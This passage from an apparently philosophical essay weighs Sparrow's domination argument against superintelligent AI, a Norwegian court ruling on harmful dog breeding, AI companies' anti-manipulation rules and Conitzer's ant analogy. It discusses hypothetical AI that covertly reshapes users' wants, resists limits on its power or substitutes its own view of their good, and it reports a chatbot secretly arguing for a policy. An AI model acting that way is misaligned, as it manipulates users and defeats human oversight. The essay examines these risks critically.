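For these philosophers, freedom is the absence of domination. In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit says that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if the stronger party can do it at will, without having to consider the interests or opinions of those affected. Pettit counts manipulation as interference, so his definition covers an AI that secretly shapes what people want. It also covers a master who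 never gives his slave an order, because he could give one at any moment.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied this definition in 2023 to Minsky's remark about machines keeping people as pets. An owner who lets a dog roam the house can still confine it at any time. Sparrow argues that people would be in the same position under a superintelligent AI, however kind it was, and would therefore be its slaves. He thinks trying to make such an AI friendly distracts from the question of whether anyone should build it.

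Sparrow argues that people would not be free under an AI that interfered only for their own good, just as they are not free under a benevolent dictator, even if the interference did not seem arbitrary. Citizens can be free under a government because they can challenge its decisions and, in the last resort, overthrow it. Writers on superintelligence generally assume that it could defeat any attempt to limit its power. If so, an AI that asked people what they wanted and carried out their decisions, as a civil service does, would still obey them only for as long as it chose to.

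Sparrow questions whether designers could make an AI unable to act against people's interests. He argues that an AI that merely never wants to harm people could still do so if it wanted to. If its design makes it unable to want this, he is unsure that it would count as an agent, and he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. Permanently fixing an AI's motives would also fix its idea of people's interests, and that idea might be wrong.

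The last of these answers seems the strongest, because it describes the same danger as reward lock-in, where an AI holds someone to the preferences they started with. The point that the AI could harm people if it wanted to is weaker on its own. A surgeon could kill a patient under anaesthetic, but that doesn't make the patient a slave. A republican can reply that surgeons answer to colleagues, regulators and courts. Sparrow's argument therefore depends less on how strong the AI is than on whether anyone can hold it to account.

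Pettit also offers a practical test of freedom, the eyeball test, which people pass if they can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow expects people to fail this test with a superintelligent AI and to try to please the AI as dogs try to please their owners. But the test works only if people sense their own position correctly. Belyaev's foxes lost their fear of their keepers but stayed in their cages, and a carer could likewise help people pass the test by making them less afraid.

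### Children and willing dependents

Parents can interfere in almost any choice a three-year-old makes, and the child cannot effectively contest it. If that were enough for objectionable domination, every childhood would involve it. The best republican answer is that relatives, teachers, doctors and courts can object on the child's behalf, and that the child will grow up. On this view, dependents don't have to be as strong as their carer, provided somebody else can restrain the carer. Restraining a superintelligent AI might require another AI, and people would then depend on the second one.

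Some adults might accept domination in exchange for large benefits. Suppose an AI could cure every disease, but only if people gave up the power to switch it off. A woman whose son was dying of cancer might accept at once, and it would be hard to tell her that her freedom mattered more than his life. Sparrow allows that people might sometimes have good reason to become an AI's pets, though he says they should regard the prospect as a threat. His argument therefore shows that even a friendly AI would have a serious drawback, but not that the drawback always outweighs the benefit. The woman's consent also wouldn't cover her great-grandchildren, who would be born under the arrangement and unable to end it.

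Domination and reshaping can occur separately. An AI could have complete power over people and never change them, while one that could only give good advice might still change them a great deal. Ending domination would therefore not prevent reshaping, but it would let people stop the reshaping once they noticed it.

### A lawsuit on behalf of dogs

Dogs can't go to court, but a Norwegian charity sued on their behalf. Norway's Animal Welfare Act forbids breeding that passes on genes that harm an animal's physical or mental functions, or that reduces its ability to behave naturally. After a dog show in 2018, the Norwegian Society for Protection of Animals, which has about 9,000 members, reported possible violations of the law to the country's Food Safety Authority. Inspectors visited several breeders but took no action. The society then sued the national kennel club, the clubs for Cavalier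 King Charles spaniels and English bulldogs, and six breeders.

In January 2022 a district court ruled against breeding either breed, but later that year an appeal court ruled only against breeding Cavaliers. The Supreme Court of Norway upheld the appeal court's decision in *HR-2023-1901-A* (October 2023).

The kennel club had argued that the case was too abstract for a court. The judges disagreed, partly because there was no official decision for anyone to challenge. The Food Safety Authority seemed to look more at individual dogs than at research on whole breeds. Owners who worried only about their own pug also overlooked the breed as a whole.

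The judges ruled three to two that it was unlawful to breed Cavaliers the way Norwegian breeders were doing. The majority accepted that at least 15% of Cavaliers develop painful forms of Chiari-like malformation or syringomyelia. Scans in 2023 of 89 Norwegian breeding dogs, presumably among the healthiest, had found spinal cord cavities in about 62%. The kennel club pointed to its new breeding rules, but an expert witness thought selection within the breed would take decades to make progress.

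About 20% of Norwegian bulldogs had moderate or severe breathing trouble, and the majority of the judges considered this, too, more suffering than the law allows. They still let bulldog breeding continue under the club's rules, which had excluded affected dogs from breeding since August 2023, because a noticeable improvement seemed possible in the short run. If that improvement doesn't come, a future court may decide differently. Justice Bergh dissented, arguing that lawmakers had never meant such a general provision to outlaw breeds that had existed almost unchanged for many years.

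The law, as the majority read it, is better suited to stopping a sudden change than one spread over a century. They judged natural behaviour by what is natural for the breed today, since the bulldog has gone from fighting bulls to living with families. On that reading, breeders can change what counts as normal, as Palmer pointed out about health. But the government papers behind the Act give hairless cats and blind hens that don't peck as examples of unlawful breeding, and the majority thought the limit might be stricter for new breeds than for familiar ones.

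The ruling had limited practical effects. Norwegians can still own and import Cavaliers, according to DogWellNet's *The Supreme Court in Norway*. The health tests required for bulldogs are the same ones the Norwegian Kennel Club already used, according to the club's *English Bulldogs can still be bred*. A year later, Dyrebeskyttelsen Norge, the society that had sued, called the effect on other breeds minimal in *Illegal dog breeding continues one year after Supreme Court verdict* (2024). It was still waiting for the government to issue detailed regulations, and complained in *Datafangst nødvendig både for Mattilsynet og for hundeavlen* (2024) that the draft made too little use of existing databases.

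### Health tests, breed standards and bans

The Norwegian judges had some evidence that testing bulldogs' breathing helps. The tests use a scale from 0, for no audible breathing noise, to 3, for severe disease.

| Bulldogs tested | Grade 0 or 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 dogs, British survey from 2016 | 56% | 29% | 15% |
| 201 dogs, survey from 2017 | 49% | 39% | 12% |
| More than 700 selected dogs, figures from 2022 | 82% | 16% | 2% |
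| Norwegian dogs, 2019 to 2023 | 80% | 15% | 5% |

Jane Ladlow, the vet who presented the 2022 figures, thought breeders had probably brought in their better dogs. Some of the dogs may also have had airway surgery before the test. The true improvement is therefore probably smaller than in the table. In Norway, the share of dogs with grade 2 or 3 was about the same among the first dogs tested as over the whole period, although breeders could still breed from some grade 2 dogs for most of that time.

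Tests for single genes have given clearer results, as with kidney disease in Persian cats and Scottish Folds with two copies of the fold gene in Japan. Changing what people want to buy has been harder. The British Kennel Club revised its breed standards in 2009, after a television documentary about sick pedigree dogs, yet French bulldogs became far more popular over the next decade. In Denmark, the French bulldog was the fifth most popular breed in 2022, although a 2019 study had found serious breathing problems in more than 40% of them, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Mapping of initiatives to prevent inherited diseases and exaggerated phenotypes in dogs*. Denmark also has a breathing test, but a report from its food authority, Fødevarestyrelsen, still recommended designing a study of whether the testing works.

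Since 2018, licensed breeders in England may not breed from a dog whose genes, body shape or health make breeding likely to harm it or its puppies. People who breed only an occasional litter usually don't need a licence. The Kennel Club opposes banning whole breeds, because such bans don't distinguish good breeding from bad and could worsen dogs' welfare. This could happen if, for example, buyers turned to careless breeders or smugglers.

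Something similar has limited the Dutch rules on breeding short-skulled dogs, which the Netherlands tightened in August 2023. Utrecht University's *Criteria for breeding healthy short-nosed dogs* explains that breeders can no longer use dogs that have had surgery to help them breathe, or mate a dog that fails the criteria with a longer-skulled one, which a temporary exception had allowed. But most puppies of the 12 breeds concerned come from abroad or from breeders outside the pedigree system, according to DogWellNet's *Challenges for pedigree dogs regulatory enforcement of brachycephalic dogs in the Netherlands*.

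The Dutch have begun to regulate owners as well as breeders. They banned the breeding of Scottish Folds and hairless Sphynx cats in 2014, but supporters of an ownership ban told the government in a public consultation that the breeding rules had too little effect and that buyers were keeping the suffering going. Since 1 January 2026, it has also been illegal to keep a cat of either breed born after that date. Dutch News' *Dutch ban new ownership of Sphynx and Scottish Fold cats* (2025) gives the fine as €1,500.

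The Netherlands may next ban keeping dogs with extremely short muzzles. The Ministry of Agriculture discussed such a ban in a letter to parliament in January 2026. Researchers are studying how the skulls of short-muzzled puppies develop, and the government has told parliament that it will use a separate risk assessment to decide which other harmful traits to cover. The cat ban is less than a year old, so it is too early to tell whether it has reduced demand.

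German law forbids breeding vertebrates when breeders can expect the offspring to inherit bodily changes that cause pain, suffering or harm. It also covers inherited behavioural disorders that involve suffering, so in principle it protects dispositions as well as bodies. Since 2022 Germany has also banned dogs with such traits from shows. But the breeding law lists no breeds or measurements, so officials have to argue over each case, and pugs are still easy to buy.

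The EU has prepared a regulation that the Dutch government expects to restrict the breeding and showing of dogs and cats with harmful traits. In the regulation's text, the Council of the EU (2026) notes that most member states have signed a 1987 European convention that contains provisions on breeding pets. Even so, most of the French bulldog's rise in popularity came after 1987.

### Who could speak for people who have changed?

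Where these measures worked, people other than the breeder and the owner had usually acted on the animals' behalf. A charity sued, vets testified, researchers measured airways and governments wrote rules. Europe's federation of companion animal vets told the Norwegian court that breeding Cavaliers should stop. These outsiders could compare Cavaliers and bulldogs with healthier dogs, and most of them did not sell puppies.

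The woman who gave up her choir also has people who might speak for her. Her brother may miss their arguments, and the other singers may remember how much she enjoyed rehearsals. She could also speak for herself, by writing down at 30 how she did and didn't want to change. Her brother and the singers would be less useful witnesses if they had all spent fifteen years talking to the same AI, so it would help if some people used different systems or none.

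But outsiders can be wrong. A dog can't contradict a charity that claims to speak for it, while the woman can say that she likes her evenings and that her life is none of the charity's business. If outsiders insisted that her wants were not really hers, they would be treating her much as colonial officials treated the people they ruled.

The Norwegian case suggests a way to avoid this. The judges restrained the breeders and left the living dogs alone. Similarly, a court could order a company to stop its AI from steering users towards a quieter life. The court wouldn't have to decide whether any user's present wants were authentic, or make anyone resume activities they had given up. Just as the charity relied on research about the whole breed, the people bringing the case would need evidence of a pattern across many users over several years, and most of that evidence would belong to the company.

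### What AI developers promise

AI companies publish rules for how their models should behave, including some about how models might reshape their users. OpenAI promises in its *Model Spec* (2025) not to let anyone use its models for manipulation or for "undermining human autonomy". Under the October 2025 version, models should also support users' ties with other people and avoid encouraging emotional reliance.

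*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules that Anthropic says have a "crucial role in our training process". (Carlsmith is the philosopher who wrote about Lewis and niceness.) Under these rules, Claude should not flatter people, exploit their psychological weaknesses or try to make them depend on it, though people may rely on it in ways they would endorse on reflection. If Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, it should take that as a sign that something has probably gone wrong.

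Claude's discomfort would be a useful warning against the kind of chatbot that Velez and colleagues tested, which secretly argued for a policy. It might not help the woman in the choir, because an AI that sincerely believed a calm life was good for her could be comfortable telling her so. Asking what she would endorse on reflection protects well against crude flattery, but as with the other tests for permissible shaping, a carer can influence the reflection too. OpenAI's commitment on manipulation mainly concerns people who misuse its models, and nobody was misusing the AI that suggested quiet evenings.

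The companies also do much of the checking themselves. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) reports the company's own early results on how well its models followed the rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes how the company revises the document and takes public feedback. Anthropic's large study of disempowerment analyzed its own users' conversations.

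Outside researchers can test the models directly, as Cheng and colleagues did when they measured flattery in 11 of them. That is like a vet examining one dog on one day. To find a slow change, researchers would need to follow the same users for years, preferably with access to their conversations, which raises privacy problems.

Anthropic writes, interprets and amends Claude's constitution itself, so the document lacks the outside check its name suggests. A constitution restrains a government because courts and voters can enforce it. An article in Lawfare criticises the company for presenting the document as a legal charter, though it also says the 84 pages look at first glance like a groundbreaking exercise in transparency. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany considers publishing the constitution a step in the right direction, but asks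 whether loyalty to Anthropic might affect the help Claude gives to researchers examining the company critically. That question matters more as critics come to rely on AI for their research.

One outside restraint is the EU's AI Act, which since February 2025 has prohibited AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. This could cover a chatbot that talked someone into a ruinous investment. A lawyer would struggle to show that missing choir practice was a significant harm, even if it went on for fifteen years.

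### Options that people cannot imagine

Even if outside checks worked and an AI sincerely did what people told it, people might be unable to give it sensible instructions. Conitzer says in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that a superintelligent AI would probably have options no human could think of. Since nobody can give an example of such an option, Conitzer imagines that ants have somehow got humans to serve them, and writes short memoirs by these humans.

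In the first memoir, the humans do what ants would recognise as helpful. They build bridges for the colonies and spear anteaters, but they learn nothing about disease, so they don't know what to do when the ants start dying in large numbers. In another, the humans are free to act as they like and get great satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on vast farms and release them beside the colonies. The ants could not have forbidden this, because they have no concept of a farm, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards.

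Stricter limits make the humans safer for the ants but less useful to them. If the humans may only give information, they can tell the ants where food is but can't explain an infection. If the humans may take only actions that ants can recognise, they can lead an infected ant away from its colony but can't make an antifungal drug.

Conitzer also imagines a rule against reshaping. The humans treat the ant hill as sacred and may not alter it or move ants into space. They fill other planets with laboratories to protect the ants from disease and meteorites, and the ants stay as they are. But the ants might have liked to live on other planets, even in slightly different hills, and the rule prevents that. An AI forbidden to change people in any way could deprive them of opportunities just as large.

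In the last memoir, a council tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides that some of them would like to travel at close to the speed of light to watch other colonies develop. The council has given up asking the ants about such things, and its members disagree. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, because ants would have to be different from what they are to understand these options. If the council just maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be relying more on its own view of what is good for ants than on what the ants wanted. So an AI that set out to obey people could end up following its own view of what is good for them when their wishes no longer settled what it should do.

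The analogy may exaggerate the gap between AI and people. Conitzer considers the possibility that AI will become only slightly better than the best human experts, in which case people could follow its explanations with enough effort and help. He finds this less plausible than an AI that is vastly better than people in some ways and worse in others, which could still be very dangerous. Unlike ants, people can also make general rules. A rule such as "Don't change what we want without telling us" covers even methods that nobody has thought of yet, but it only works if people can understand what the AI tells them. The Norwegian judges weren't vets, but they could rule on Cavaliers because experts explained syringomyelia to them.

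Throughout the memoirs, Conitzer assumes that human brains stay roughly as they are. An AI could instead make people intelligent enough to understand its options, but it would have to change them before they could fully judge whether they wanted the change.
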